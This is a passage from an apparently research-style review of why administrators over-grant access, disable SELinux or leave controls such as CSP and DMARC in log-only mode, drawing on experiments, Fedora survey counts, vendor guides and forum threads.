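In one problem, a student volunteer could not open the current year's graduate applications. Four of the ten people without the report added the volunteer to the group of admissions officers, who could also read financial records. Only one person with the report made an insecure fix, by making the same change after ignoring the section on what else it would allow. Nobody made an insecure fix on the easiest problem.

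Another problem suggests that a more informative message isn't always enough. The log showed that a permission was missing somewhere along a file's path, but not which directory lacked it. Three participants searched for the message online and copied forum commands that opened every directory on the path to all users of the machine.

In both studies, the tools cut the time people spent on a problem by more than 60%. This fits the effort theories, which predict that people will over-grant less if the proper fix becomes quicker. However, the tools also gave people information they lacked, so the studies don't isolate the effect of saving effort.

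Neither study included an SELinux problem. Multiview failed to diagnose 23 of the 112 real cases the team tried it on, and 12 of those 23 involved SELinux. SELinux's log already contains roughly the details that SecLog adds to other programs, but an administrator who finds the log entry still has to choose between correcting a label, adding a rule and changing a switch. For SELinux, a tool that compares fixes might therefore help more than a better message would.

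### Answering the same warning again

A click-through warning blocks an action but lets the user override the block, and the same person may see it hundreds of times. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) tested habituation over days and weeks, whereas the earlier experiments they reviewed had each measured it at a single point in time. They first put 15 people in a brain scanner for half an hour a day on five consecutive days and tracked their eyes as they looked at repeated warnings. Attention fell with repetition and only partly recovered overnight.

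The scanner could not show whether people obeyed the warnings, so the team ran a field experiment with 102 students. Each weekday for three weeks, the students had to install and rank three apps from an online store that the researchers had secretly built. Before each installation, a warning listed what the app could do. The researchers told students to reject any app that asked for one of four dangerous permissions, such as deleting their photos or charging purchases to their credit card. Every student passed a quiz on these permissions before starting. The students saw an average of about five warnings a day, far fewer than the 260 images a day in the scanner.

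Students whose warnings always looked the same rejected 87% of dangerous apps at the start of the three weeks and 55% by the end. The store kept changing the colours, symbols or animation of the warning for the other students, whose rejection rate fell only to 76%.

Ignorance is unlikely to explain the decline, because students rated their concern about the dangerous permissions at 6.0 out of 7 on average in a survey at the end. Effort may explain some of the decline, because anyone who rejected an app had to find another to make up the three. But both groups had that extra work, so the 21-point gap between them at the end is good evidence that the warning's appearance mattered. The 11-point fall among students who saw changing warnings is harder to interpret, because they may have got used to the warnings despite the changes, grown tired of the task, or noticed that nothing bad happened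 when they installed a dangerous app.

Newer work adds limited evidence. In *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects*, Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues (2020) again used brain imaging, which measures the response to a repeated warning but not whether people heed it. *A Meta-Study on Replication Papers in Usable Security & Privacy* (2026) describes a 2019 attempt by Busse and colleagues to repeat an earlier habituation experiment, and indicates that they could not reproduce the original data. They had added a payment and changed the analysis, so either change may explain the mismatch.

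*Safety Nudges* (2026) studied warnings about chatbot risks during people's own use of chatbots. Every participant had a period without visible warnings and then a period with them, so changes in behaviour could also reflect different tasks or a growing awareness of being studied. The paper calls for longer trials to find out whether attention lasts once the novelty has gone. The three-week app store experiment therefore remains the stronger evidence on how obedience changes over time.

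### Ability without the pressures of work

The experiments on policies and repairs show what people can do when security is part of the task and they have time for it. In the worked example of a repair, the administrator lost two hours that she needed for something else. A participant in an experiment has already set aside the time, and no manager is waiting for the website to come back. So if a participant grants every privilege on a table, the reason is more likely to be lack of knowledge than a heavy workload.

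Administrators at work may fail at a different rate. They may know their own systems better and have colleagues to ask, or they may have five minutes where the participants had thirty. The experiments also don't rule out carelessness, because an over-grant on a test machine exposes nobody's data and participants had little reason to worry about the consequences. In interviews after the SecLog experiment, people who had granted every privilege in the PostgreSQL problems said they would have granted only the necessary one if they had seen the better message. That supports the explanation based on knowledge, but they may have said it to please the researchers, who had written the message.

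The students in the app store experiment had more at stake personally, because they used their own phones and the researchers warned that they might lose course credit for reviewing too many dangerous apps. But the researchers didn't vary the stakes, so the results can't show how much they mattered.

To study motive, researchers would have to keep the problem's difficulty the same and vary administrators' reasons for solving it well, for example by giving some of them a tight deadline. None of these experiments did so. Drift would be even harder to test because it takes years.

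## Counts of how often SELinux is switched off

The most useful counts of real machines come from Fedora, a free version of Linux that Red Hat sponsors, and most of the machines in them had SELinux on. People who write about Linux often assume that most administrators turn it off. Wallen (2021), in *Why it's time to stop setting SELinux to Permissive or Disabled*, complained that too many people neglect it on data-centre systems, and admitted that he had long disabled it or run it in log-only mode himself, but he gave no count. *USEC* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a rival system, states in its abstract, also without a count, that "many enterprise Linux deployments disable SELinux by default".

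### The Fedora survey

Fedora invited its users to run Smolt, a program that reported their machine's hardware and some of its settings. Morris (2008) wrote in the mailing-list thread *SELinux smolt stats* that in February 2008 the Smolt website showed SELinux enabled on 46.7% of 347,347 machines. Another list member asked whether this meant that more people disliked SELinux than liked it.

The figure was far too low because Smolt counted machines with no SELinux data as disabled, as Walsh (2008) explained in the same thread. Smolt had collected SELinux's status only since Fedora 8, but the total included machines running older versions. Morris then asked for a query limited to Fedora 8, which showed that 94% of those machines had SELinux enabled. He confirmed that "enabled" did not imply enforcing mode, so the 94% could include machines on which SELinux blocked nothing.

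By December 2008 the survey distinguished between modes. Anderson (2008), in *SElinux on upgraded machines*, posted the results for about 175,000 machines.

| Reported status | Machines | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcing | 132,704 | 75.7% |
| Disabled | 17,276 | 9.9% |
| "targeted" | 14,458 | 8.2% |
| Permissive (log-only) | 5,484 | 3.1% |
| Not installed | 5,459 | 3.1% |

The third row is a data error, since "targeted" is the name of a policy, not a mode. A separate tally in the same results shows 149,907 machines with SELinux enabled, about 11,700 more than the enforcing and permissive rows combined, so most of the machines in that row must have had it enabled. The enforcing share was between 76%, if none of those 11,700 machines were enforcing, and 82%, if all of them were.

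At least 13% of the machines whose owners answered the survey, more than 22,000 in all, had SELinux disabled or in log-only mode, so it was blocking nothing on them.

The share with SELinux enabled was 94% in February and 85.5% in December. The February query covered only Fedora 8 and the December results may include other versions, so the difference doesn't show that people were switching SELinux off in between.

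The survey's latest figure is lower again, at 68.9%. In July 2010 a developer wrote on a Fedora mailing list that nobody he knew enabled SELinux and that, according to Smolt, about half of users did. Sundaram (2010), in *Developers of packages please pay attention to selinux labeling*, replied with the 68.9% figure and added that the survey's data had "some gaps". The fall from 85.5% may be real or may come from those gaps. The exchange suggests that the common claim persists because experienced developers mostly know other experienced developers, who may well disable SELinux more often than the average user.

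### Machines the survey missed

Users chose whether to take part, and Kreuter (2008) warned in the February thread that the results were not an unbiased sample of Fedora's users. The direction of the bias is hard to guess, because people willing to send Fedora a report may be keener than average on its recommended settings, or they may be enthusiasts who like to change things.

The survey is also weak evidence about servers. In *SELinux removed from desktop cd spin?*, Farris used its results to argue that ordinary desktop machines were by far the most common kind. Another developer pointed out that Smolt missed most, if not all, automated installations, and Farris accepted the correction. Companies with hundreds of servers usually install them automatically, so the survey probably missed the machines that the common claim is about.

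Servers could have SELinux switched off more or less often than desktops. When someone on the mailing list of CentOS, a free counterpart of Red Hat's system, asked for statistics from production machines, Peltier (2012), in *selinux on/off percentage*, could describe only his own. Almost all of his servers were in enforcing mode, but none of his desktops were, because he found SELinux very difficult to manage in his research environment. A web-hosting company might have the opposite pattern, because some hosting software does not work with SELinux.

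A search found no newer counts from Red Hat's own data, Android phones (which also use SELinux) or cloud providers, although one may exist. Red Hat's Insights service collects configuration reports from customers' machines, but an incident in 2024 showed how little its engineers could then see. Horky (2025) recounts in *The SELinux problem that cast months-long shadow* that a change to the reporting program made it keep encryption keys in a new temporary directory, where SELinux did not allow the encryption tool to write. The program crashed, and an old setting prevented it from restarting, so the affected machines stopped both reporting and updating the program.

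Horky, who wrote the faulty change, says it affected recent versions of Red Hat's system with SELinux enabled. At emergency meetings, the team did not know how many customers or machines were affected, or how to find out. Engineers have since gained access to usage trends.

The incident also points to a problem with using a reporting program to measure SELinux use. Machines in log-only mode would presumably have kept reporting, so if Red Hat had counted its customers' machines in those weeks, it would have missed many of those in enforcing mode and overestimated the share with SELinux off.

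### Installation guides that switch it off

A count of machines with SELinux off does not show who decided to turn it off or why. Many administrators may simply have followed another product's instructions.

Kubernetes is widely used software for running applications in containers, which package a program with the files it needs and separate it from the rest of the machine. Its v1.36 installation guide, *Installing kubeadm*, includes a step for Red Hat-based systems that puts SELinux into log-only mode, which the guide says "effectively" disables it. The guide explains that some containers, such as those that run the network, need access to the host machine's files. Administrators who know how to configure SELinux can leave it on, but they may need settings that the installation tool does not support.

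The kubeadm installation guide describes turning off SELinux enforcement as necessary until Kubernetes supports SELinux better, but the instruction is about ten years old. Berkus (2016), in *Kubeadm vs. SELinux*, criticised the official instructions for turning off enforcement, but found it hard to object when installation hung with SELinux enabled. At one stage the instructions turned enforcement off only until the next restart. Georgiev, in *install-kubeadm*, made the change permanent because a machine that returned to enforcing mode after a restart could break the cluster.

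cPanel, a control panel that hosting companies use to manage customers' websites, goes further. cPanel's *Installation Guide* for AlmaLinux, a free system compatible with Red Hat's, requires administrators to disable SELinux and keep it disabled. Log-only mode works too, but cPanel advises against it because it fills the logs. The same page recommends turning off the operating system's firewall during installation but setting up another one afterwards. For SELinux it suggests no replacement. On Ubuntu, a version of Linux that comes with AppArmor instead, cPanel says that AppArmor can stay on, so the objection is to SELinux and not to mandatory access control in general.

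Other suppliers give similar instructions. Chef, which makes server configuration software, requires log-only mode for its Chef 360 platform. Fortinet sells security products, yet the *SELinux* page in its guide to version 7.2.0 of one product treats disabling SELinux as good practice and warns that enabling it may affect performance. Jiang and colleagues add that a Dell storage program fails to start in enforcing mode, and that Oracle does not support SELinux on one of its file systems.

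Cloud providers have also turned off SELinux enforcement before customers received their servers. According to Ctrl blog, Linode and Vultr, which rent out servers, did this with Fedora until Fedora 27. A survey of those servers would have made it look as if many administrators had switched SELinux off, although some had probably never thought about it.

Unlike drift, these guides could explain why an administrator turns SELinux off on the day she installs a system, when she may never have seen a false denial.

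The effort theories apply better to the supplier. Jiang and colleagues describe what a company must do to protect a single program with SELinux. It has to define several new types, make sure each version of Linux labels the program's files correctly, and write rules that refer to types belonging to the operating system. A small change in the operating system can then require edits in several places. Telling customers to disable SELinux takes one line in a guide, and the customers bear most of the loss if an attacker gets in. Herley makes the same point about banks and their customers, but with the roles reversed.

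Developers who work with SELinux off are also less likely to notice that their software breaks when it is on. The developer who wrote to Fedora's list in 2010 called this "a bit of a catch 22", because experienced people disable SELinux after it causes them trouble, so they don't test their programs with it, and the next users run into the same trouble. Sundaram replied that anyone who maintains a Fedora package without testing it in enforcing mode is not doing a good job.

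This can happen even at Red Hat, the company that does most to promote SELinux. Neither the manual nor the automated tests of its own reporting program checked for denials before the 2024 failure. A support engineer had already complained in 2022 that the program was causing many denials, and Red Hat put that one program into log-only mode in *RHBA 2023:0112* (2023). Pytela's *Make insights_client_t an unconfined domain* then proposed freeing it from SELinux's restrictions altogether. Red Hat later tried to confine the part that collects the data, but withdrew the new rules from version 9.7 because that part was not ready, according to *Revert selinux-policy rules to back insights-core policy module*. Red Hat relaxed the rules for only this program, whereas cPanel requires its customers to remove them for every program.

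### How much the policy tries to confine

The number of false denials depends partly on how much of the system a policy covers. A strict policy confines every program, so nothing runs unless someone has written rules for it. Fedora introduced SELinux with a strict policy in 2004, found that it disrupted too much ordinary use, and later that year switched to the targeted policy, which confines mainly network services. In Anderson's figures, 88.1% of machines used the targeted policy.

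The retreat to a targeted policy probably did a lot to keep SELinux switched on, since most of what people do on a desktop no longer triggered it. But the survey began recording SELinux's status only in late 2007, so there is no earlier figure for comparison. The retreat also changes what the survey's results mean, because a machine in enforcing mode under a targeted policy applies default-deny to its web server but not to most of the programs its owner starts.

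Fedora and Red Hat have since confined more services, which has brought back some of the earlier problems. One Fedora developer explained that SELinux kept producing bugs because each release extended the policy and so gave more protection. Another, Kofler, objected that this added hundreds of new policy bugs to every release while much of Fedora remained uncovered. Red Hat is still extending the policy on a small scale. In version 9.3 it confined seven more services that had previously run without restrictions, according to Red Hat's *10.3. SELinux*.

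### Enforcing by default, with exceptions

openSUSE, another version of Linux, recently made the opposite kind of change. Hu (2025), in *Announcement*, told users that new installations of Tumbleweed, its continuously updated edition, would have SELinux in enforcing mode instead of AppArmor. Existing machines would keep AppArmor, and anyone installing a new one could still choose it. DeMaio (2025), in *Tumbleweed Adopts SELinux as Default*, described the response as largely positive.

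One user who replied to Hu predicted that people who couldn't find a proper fix would put SELinux in log-only mode or disable it "and never think about it again". Another argued that AppArmor let users switch off the rules for one troublesome program, whereas SELinux would in practice be all or nothing. SELinux does allow log-only mode for a single service, but experienced users who don't know about that option or find it impractical will probably choose a setting that affects the whole machine.

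A third user had moved his machine to SELinux voluntarily and found that it blocked all his games. These were Windows games, which run on Linux through translation software. According to openSUSE's *SELinux* (2025), this software has to modify the code of some libraries (shared program code) after loading them into memory. SELinux forbids this by default because attackers use similar techniques to take over programs. A single policy setting permits it, but the setting applies to every program on the machine that SELinux doesn't otherwise confine, not just games.

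openSUSE's security team had at first refused to change the default. Cathy, in *Wine/Proton not working reliably with default SELinux configuration*, answered an earlier complaint by recommending that affected users turn on the switch themselves, because turning it on for everybody would make the policy less secure. By June 2025 openSUSE had found a compromise. Anyone who installs its own packages of Steam or Lutris, two programs for running games, now automatically gets a small extra package that turns on the switch. Users who install them in another format, which openSUSE doesn't control, have to add the package by hand.

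This limits the damage to machines whose owners play such games. On those machines the package still grants too much, because a web browser or document viewer gains the same freedom as the game. openSUSE says it wants to learn what games need and tighten the settings over time, but so far the number of relaxed settings has grown from one in June 2025 to three in the version in openSUSE's *selinux-policy-gaming*. Relaxing the other two lets programs run code from areas of memory that normally hold only data.

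The compromise might still be better than the alternative, because a player who can't start a game and doesn't understand SELinux could easily disable it, which would also remove the confinement of every network service. There is no count of how many Tumbleweed users did this before the package existed, or how many do now.

SUSE, the company behind openSUSE, made a larger exception for its business customers. According to SUSE, version 16 of its server system comes with SELinux in enforcing mode and more than 440 policy modules (sets of rules for particular programs). But installing the components for SAP, business software that many large companies use for accounts and stock, switches the whole machine to log-only mode. SUSE's *Using SELinux with SAP Workloads* describes this as a way for administrators to review their setup before turning enforcement back on.

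SUSE already runs SAP's software without SELinux restrictions, so log-only (permissive) mode mainly removes protection from everything else on the machine, which makes it an odd choice in that respect. SUSE seems to have hesitated over the choice. In July, Segitz (2025) logged a change in *File selinux-policy-sapenablement.changes of Package selinux-policy-sapenablement* that set SELinux "to permissive again".

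In 2025, Oracle also made log-only mode the default for new installations of Exadata, its system for running large databases, but updated machines kept whatever mode they had before. A count that recorded only whether SELinux was enabled would include all the new Exadata and SAP machines, even though SELinux blocks nothing on them unless an administrator changes the mode.

### Fewer ways to disable it

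Red Hat has removed one way to disable SELinux, which was to edit a configuration file. It deprecated this method in version 8.4, as its *Change procedure to disable selinux* notes, and dropped it in 9.0. Administrators who want to disable SELinux completely now have to change the machine's boot settings. Fedora planned the same change for Fedora 34, and its *Remove support for SELinux runtime disable* (2020) says that switching to log-only mode would work as before.

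By stopping people from disabling SELinux on a running system, the change lets Linux lock the parts of its memory that call on SELinux. This makes those parts harder for an attacker to tamper with, which is the main benefit of the change.

Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9 removed the option to disable SELinux completely through `/etc/selinux/config`, but this probably has little effect on how many machines SELinux protects. According to Red Hat's *9.0 Release Notes*, if an administrator disables SELinux in that file, the machine starts with SELinux enabled but loads no policy, so there are no rules to enforce. cPanel's guide still recommends editing the file, including for the AlmaLinux versions that correspond to Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9 and 10, so hosting companies that follow it run without SELinux's protection.

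### What disabling it costs

The harm from switching SELinux off depends on the attacks it would have stopped. One of the clearest examples is an attack on runc, the program that starts containers for Docker and many Kubernetes systems. In February 2019 researchers disclosed a flaw that let a malicious container overwrite runc on the host machine and take control of it. Red Hat reported that SELinux in enforcing mode blocked the attack on Red Hat Enterprise Linux 7. In log-only mode, which the Kubernetes guide recommends, SELinux would not have blocked it.

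Even in enforcing mode, SELinux did not prevent the attack with one of Fedora's container packages, which ran its containers under a type meant for the more trusted software that manages them.

SELinux also failed to stop Dirty COW, a Linux kernel flaw disclosed in 2016. The flaw let ordinary users alter files they were only allowed to read, and from there take over the machine. SELinux's targeted policy leaves most programs that users start unconfined, and the flaw altered files without the normal write request, which is when SELinux would have checked.

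## Log-only modes that never become enforcement

Log-only modes are mostly meant for trials before enforcement, and SUSE presents log-only mode on its SAP servers this way. Red Hat's *Permanent Changes in SELinux States and Modes* tells administrators to switch to enforcing mode if the log shows no denials. Otherwise, they correct the labels or rules responsible and keep checking the log until no new denials appear. Counts of websites and email domains suggest that many owners take years to reach that point and that some give up.

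### Fedora's own servers

The team that runs Fedora's servers went through this cycle. Its ticket for the project, on Fedora's public issue tracker, begins with an admission that staff had "resolved" earlier SELinux problems by disabling SELinux. In 2008, engineer Luke Macken began working through the denials with Dan Walsh, who worked on the SELinux policy at Red Hat.

Some of the causes were similar to what had blocked the administrator's website. The team kept web applications in `/srv/web`, for example, and had to label the directory as web content. They stored each correction in their configuration software so that it would apply to similar machines too. Macken sent Walsh all the denials every week, and if the policy itself was wrong, they had it fixed for everyone who used it.

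Even with that help, which few administrators have, the work was slow. The team missed its Fedora 10 target and moved it to Fedora 11. In September 2008, Macken (2008) wrote in *SELinux status update* that they were "getting close" to being able to switch every system to enforcing mode. The following May, Macken (2009) announced in *SELinux lockdown* that nine groups of servers were in enforcing mode, all after at least a month without a denial.

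A later list in the ticket covers nearly 150 machines. About half were in enforcing mode, a third were in log-only mode, and the rest had SELinux disabled. All the application servers were in log-only mode, although the team had described three of them as "all set" early in the project. In October 2012 almost every server was logging the same denial, because a monitoring program was trying to read a file about the machine's disks. One contributor spent two months trying to find out why the team's fix wasn't reaching the servers.

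The ticket's last count has 207 machines in enforcing mode, 166 in log-only mode and two with SELinux disabled. Of the 166, 115 were builders, which compile software packages, and the team had yet to test whether they would work in enforcing mode. Among the other 260 machines, 80% were enforcing. The team closed the ticket once it was deploying all new machines in enforcing mode, although Fedora's *SELinux Infrastructure SOP*, its written procedure, describes starting a machine in log-only mode and switching later. (The closing comment says the builders had moved to "permissive", which they were in already, so the writer may have meant enforcing.)

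### Why the log stays busy

One difficulty in moving from log-only mode to enforcement is that some jobs rarely run. McGrath (2009), in *CVS1 and selinux*, told colleagues that another Fedora server was now enforcing and asked them to watch for oddities, because some of its processes "aren't run very often". A month without logged denials is weak evidence that a yearly job will work under enforcement, since there is about a 92% chance that the job did not run that month.

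Waiting a full year would catch the job, but software updates keep adding new denials. Suppose a machine runs twenty programs, and each triggers a new kind of denial once a year on average, at random times. The chance of a month without a new denial is then about 19% for the whole machine, compared with 92% for any single program. An administrator who waits for the whole machine to stop producing new denials may therefore wait indefinitely, but can make progress by enforcing the policy one program at a time, as SELinux allows.

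Someone also has to read the log. Macken did this for Fedora, but in many organisations it is nobody's job. Because a log-only control blocks nothing, no failure prompts anyone to check it.

An administrator who switches a machine to enforcing mode also takes a personal risk. If the payroll job fails the next morning, her colleagues will know who changed the setting. They are more likely to blame the attacker or the flawed program if she leaves the machine in log-only mode and someone breaks in a year later. In the earlier worked example, the administrator bore only 1% of the loss from a breach, but she might bear most of the blame for an outage. This is an inference from her incentives, and none of the counts below measures blame directly.

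### Content Security Policy

Websites and email domains publish their security settings, so researchers can count them without the owners' help. Windows application control, which restricts the programs that can run on a computer, also has a log-only mode, but outsiders can't see which companies use it.

A website can send browsers a Content Security Policy (CSP), which lists the sources from which they may load scripts and other content. If the policy is report-only, the browser loads everything and reports what it would have blocked.

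Roth, Barron and colleagues (2020), in *Complex Security Policy?*, used the Internet Archive's saved copies of 10,000 popular websites to follow their policies from 2012 to 2018. They found 449 sites that had tried restricting content in report-only form. Only 130 of these (29%) went on to enforce such a restriction. Another 86 enforced a CSP only for simpler purposes, such as requiring encrypted connections, and 233 never enforced one at all. (The paper's introduction gives 251 for the last group, but only 233 fits the other figures.)

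The 29% may understate how many sites eventually succeed, because those that began testing in 2018 had little time to finish. Stopping also doesn't always mean the method failed, because a trial is meant to show whether enforcement would break a site, and some owners presumably learned from the reports that it would.

Airbnb took more than three years to settle on an enforced Content Security Policy (CSP) with a limited list of script sources. It began testing in November 2014 with 17 permitted sources. By the time it first enforced a policy, in May 2015, it had widened the list to include any site with an encrypted connection. It switched the policy off after eight days and restored it two weeks later. By December 2017 it had changed the policy another 222 times, and the policy still allowed scripts from any encrypted site. Airbnb settled on a limited list in March 2018. ResearchGate, a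 network for scientists, made 29 attempts at an enforced policy, went back to report-only mode in September 2018, and dropped CSP that November.

Far more sites now enforce a Content Security Policy (CSP) than run one in report-only mode. Helme's *Top 1 Million Analysis* (2026) counted 170,057 sites with an enforced CSP in June 2026 and 9,979 with a report-only one, a ratio of about 17 to one. In August 2015 the ratio was about six to one.

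However, many of the enforced policies permit too much. The `unsafe-inline` setting lets the browser run scripts written directly into a page, which may include malicious ones inserted by an attacker. Report URI's *10 years of watching the web*, based on the same crawl, found this setting in 46.8% of policies. HTTP Archive's *Security*, a chapter of its 2025 report on the web, found it in 92% of policies that restrict scripts, but many CSPs serve other purposes. Browsers ignore the setting in some circumstances, so not all of these policies are ineffective.

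A site that enforces a policy with `unsafe-inline` has left log-only mode by allowing too much. Roth and colleagues suspect that policies are so loose partly because most sites never test them in report-only mode. Report URI, which sells a service for collecting CSP reports, also recommends more testing. But it calls keeping `unsafe-inline` "the rational choice" for an owner who doesn't know which scripts the site runs and might break it by guessing.

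### DMARC

DMARC lets the owner of an email domain tell other mail servers what to do with messages that claim to come from the domain but fail checks on their origin. The owner can choose "reject", so that servers refuse the messages, or "quarantine", so that servers treat them as suspicious, usually by marking them as spam. The third option, "none", is a log-only mode in which servers take no action but can send the owner reports.

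*Revisiting Email Spoofing Attacks* (2018) found that about 78% of the DMARC records among a million popular domains had a policy of "none" in early 2018. The share has since fallen, but recent counts differ on how far. For *From Matrix to Metrics*, Länge, Ballreich and colleagues (2026) scanned the same 100,000 domains every day from April to December 2025. Berezin (2026) runs a daily count of the top million, described in *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail*. The other figures come from Report URI, the Internet Society, and the *2026 DMARC Adoption & Enforcement Report* (2026) by EasyDMARC, which sells DMARC services.

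| Source | Date of count | Share of DMARC records not fully enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Länge and colleagues | April 2025 | 51% |
| EasyDMARC | Early 2026 | 56% |
| Report URI | June 2026 | 51% |
| Berezin | July 2026 | 53% |
| Internet Society | 2026 | 36% |

The definitions vary slightly. Berezin's 53% includes domains that enforce their policy on only some messages. Länge and colleagues leave most of those out of their 51%, but they count domains that reject forged messages from their main address but exempt subdomains, which an attacker can make up. That may account for part of the gap between their figure and the Internet Society's.

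Many of these owners are not in the cycle because they have not asked for reports. The most common record in Berezin's data contains only a policy of "none". About one in five domains with a record, 90,746 in all, publish it with or without the final semicolon. Berezin thinks the owners copied it to satisfy a checklist and never looked at it again.

Others have considered enforcement and decided against it. Sean Kamath, who runs mail servers for his family, commented on Berezin's article that he feared "quarantine" would worsen his existing delivery problems and that he had no time to process the reports. Nobody at work would blame him for lost email, so fear of blame can't fully explain why administrators stall.

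### Permanently stuck or slowly moving

A single count can't show whether the domains at "none" are stuck there. Suppose every annual count finds 50,000 of them. They could be the same 50,000 each year, or 25,000 owners could move on each year while another 25,000 arrive. If the total is steady, the average time a domain spends in log-only mode is

average stay = number in log-only mode / number entering each year

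With 25,000 arrivals a year, the average stay is two years. With 2,500, it is twenty. The count is 50,000 in both cases.

New domains can also make enforcement appear to decline. Berezin found that the enforced share fell by 0.44 percentage points in thirty days. Some owners may have loosened their policies, but enough new domains starting at "none" would lower the share even if no owner had changed a policy.

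The daily scans by Länge and colleagues avoid this problem by following individual domains. In April 2025, 19,625 domains were collecting reports under a policy of "none" or something equally weak. By December, 968 of them had moved to rejecting all forged messages and another 1,257 to at least quarantining them, with reports still switched on. Together, these made up 11% of the original group. At that rate, half the group would have moved to enforcement after a little under four years. Owners who find the change easiest probably make it first, so the rest may take longer.

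Länge and colleagues found 185 domains that went from having no record to a policy of at least "quarantine" and then back to no record. They suspect that too many legitimate messages had failed the checks. The owners of these domains skipped the log-only stage and may have discovered the problem when email went missing.

Even this series covers only eight months. In that time, 89% of all the domains, including those without DMARC, kept the same configuration, but the period is too short to distinguish an owner who reviews her policy once a year from one who has forgotten it.

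### Deadlines and defaults

A deadline for enforcement can shift blame to whoever leaves a control in log-only mode, because the delay becomes a visible failure. In 2017 a directive ordered US federal agencies to enforce DMARC by a deadline. MediaPost's *A 'D' For DMARC* later reported enforcement rates of 73% for the federal government, 21% for the Fortune 500 and 11% for US health care. The study it quotes attributes low rates elsewhere to complicated email systems and the fear of "accidentally blocking good senders".

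The directive probably helped, but agencies differ from companies in other ways, and MediaPost gives no federal rate from before 2017 for comparison. According to EasyDMARC, more than 80% of the Fortune 500 enforced DMARC by early 2026, although the directive never applied to them. Large organisations can evidently enforce DMARC without such an order, so the directive may mainly have led agencies to do so sooner.

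In 2024, Google and Yahoo began requiring anyone who sends large volumes of email to their users to publish a DMARC record, and Microsoft followed in 2025. This requirement is weaker because a policy of "none" is enough. EasyDMARC found valid records on 29.1% of the top 1.8 million domains in 2023 and 52.1% in early 2026. Berezin reports that the number of records jumped after the 2024 rules but the share that enforce did not rise correspondingly, and concludes that many owners met the requirement and went no further. Publishing a record is still the right first step for an owner who intends to move to enforcement.

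BetaNews' *Less than eight percent of top domains implement the toughest DMARC protection* reports EasyDMARC figures that seem to favour mandates. The share of phishing emails accepted in the United States fell from 68.8% in 2023 to 14.2% in 2025, while countries with voluntary guidance or none, such as the Netherlands and Qatar, improved little. This is weak evidence because the figures compare whole countries and measure phishing instead of DMARC policies.

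A deadline also doesn't make violations stop appearing in the log any sooner. An administrator who has to enforce a policy before it is ready can accept some outages or loosen the rules until nothing breaks, as many websites have done with `unsafe-inline`. If the only requirement is that enforcement is on, either choice meets it.

Changing the default avoids some of this. Report URI observes that security features have spread quickly when a large provider switched them on for its customers, while features that need continuing attention from each site have lagged. A provider can't easily switch on a script policy for its customers, because it doesn't know which scripts each site needs. But Fedora's team could make enforcing mode the default for new servers. If a machine is in enforcing mode from its first day, the false denials from its regular jobs appear while someone is still setting it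 up, before anyone depends on it.

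## Over-broad fixes and disabled certificate checks in forums and source code

Administrators who can't work out why a system is refusing access often ask on public forums, and the threads record what they tried. In *How do system administrators resolve access-denied issues in the real world?* (2017), Xu, Naing, Lu and Zhou used such records to study how people fix false denials at work. Busch, Klostermeyer and colleagues report in *From Paranoia to Compliance* (2026) that the sample had 486 real cases, some from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Xu and colleagues consider a fix correct only if it allows the intended access and nothing more.

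The 38.1% that Shen and colleagues cite comes from this study. It is the share of cases in which administrators introduced a security misconfiguration, or about 185 cases if the percentage covers the whole sample.

### Trial and error

Xu and colleagues trace many of these mistakes to trial and error. Shen and colleagues give an example from vsftpd, a file-sharing program. A user could not download a video, and the log showed only "Permission denied". The administrator opened the file to every account on the machine, then changed its owner, then removed a list that restricted who could log in, but none of this helped. The `deny_file` setting, which blocks files whose names match a pattern, was the cause, and the right fix was to change the pattern.

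Two of those three guesses gave more people access. Unless the administrator reversed them, they stayed in force after the video was available.

Xu and colleagues argue that a fundamental reason for the guessing is that programs give administrators too little information. Shen and colleagues found, for instance, that Apache logged the same general message whether it refused a request because of its type, the visitor's network address or a variable on the server. Cherokee, another web server, logged nothing when it refused to open a directory, until its developers accepted a message that the team had proposed. Developers do improve these messages, but usually as an afterthought. Apache's history includes 511 revisions to messages about refused access.

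Forum threads can't show that a better message would have prevented a particular mistake. The SecLog experiment, in which clearer messages almost eliminated insecure fixes, is stronger evidence that better messages prevent mistakes.

### Advice from strangers

Some over-broad grants come from advice on forums. In their paper on Multiview, Shen and colleagues describe a thread about an Apache server that was refusing access. The answer with the most votes was to disable Apache's access control completely. An Apache configuration can start with a rule that denies access to the whole file system, then make exceptions for particular directories. The Apache project's wiki says of this rule, "Under no condition should it be altered", and tells administrators to edit or add the settings for the directory they need.

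Either fix makes the page load. Voters can tell whether an answer worked for them but not easily what else it exposed, so they probably reward answers more for restoring access than for doing so safely.

Forum advice on file permissions has the same weakness. A web server needs permission to pass through every directory above the file it serves, and forum answers commonly suggest opening all those directories to every account on the machine. *Automatic Methods to Enhance Server Systems in Access Control Diagnosis* (Shen, 2022) describes a case in which Apache lacked this permission on one directory. Apache's account already belonged to the directory's group, so the administrator needed only to give that group the permission.

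Three participants in the Multiview experiment copied the broader fix from forums. Two others with the same problem blamed the web server's configuration instead and tried letting all users in.

### People who never post

The 38.1% figure describes people who got stuck and needed help. Busch and colleagues, who studied 316 Stack Exchange posts about making systems harder to attack, acknowledge that such data leave out problems people solved themselves. Anyone can join these sites, so the people asking may also be less experienced than the average administrator.

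The effect could be large. Suppose 1,000 administrators each meet a false denial, 100 of them ask on a forum, and 38 of those who ask over-grant. If the other 900 all make a proper repair, the true rate of over-granting is 3.8%, a tenth of the 38% seen on the forum. However, people who disable a control straight away have no reason to post either. If 400 of the 900 do that, 43.8% of all the administrators have got round the control, which is more than the forum's 38%. Forum data therefore overstate how often people fail to find a proper fix, but may understate how often they disable the control without looking for one.

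Shen collected 272 threads that had a comment marked as the answer. Only 93 were about refused access, and he excluded 29 of those because they gave no concrete cause. This selection would probably leave out a thread whose author gave up and turned the control off without saying so.

The experiments avoid part of the problem, because the researchers chose the participants and saw every fix. But the researchers based the tasks on real cases, many of them from forums, so the tasks may be harder than what administrators usually face.

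The people in Busch and colleagues' sample wanted to tighten their systems, and access control was still among the areas they found hardest. Of their 316 questions, 122 had no answer. Difficulty with access rules is evidently not just an excuse for loosening them.

Evidence from outside forums also suggests that over-broad settings are common. *Testing Access-Control Configuration Changes for Web Applications* (2025) examined 193 public configurations on Docker Hub, a library of ready-made software packages for running in containers. The paper's tool shows which requests a change to the settings would newly allow or deny. It found 168 previously unknown vulnerabilities in 72 of the packages, and maintainers confirmed 54 and fixed 44.

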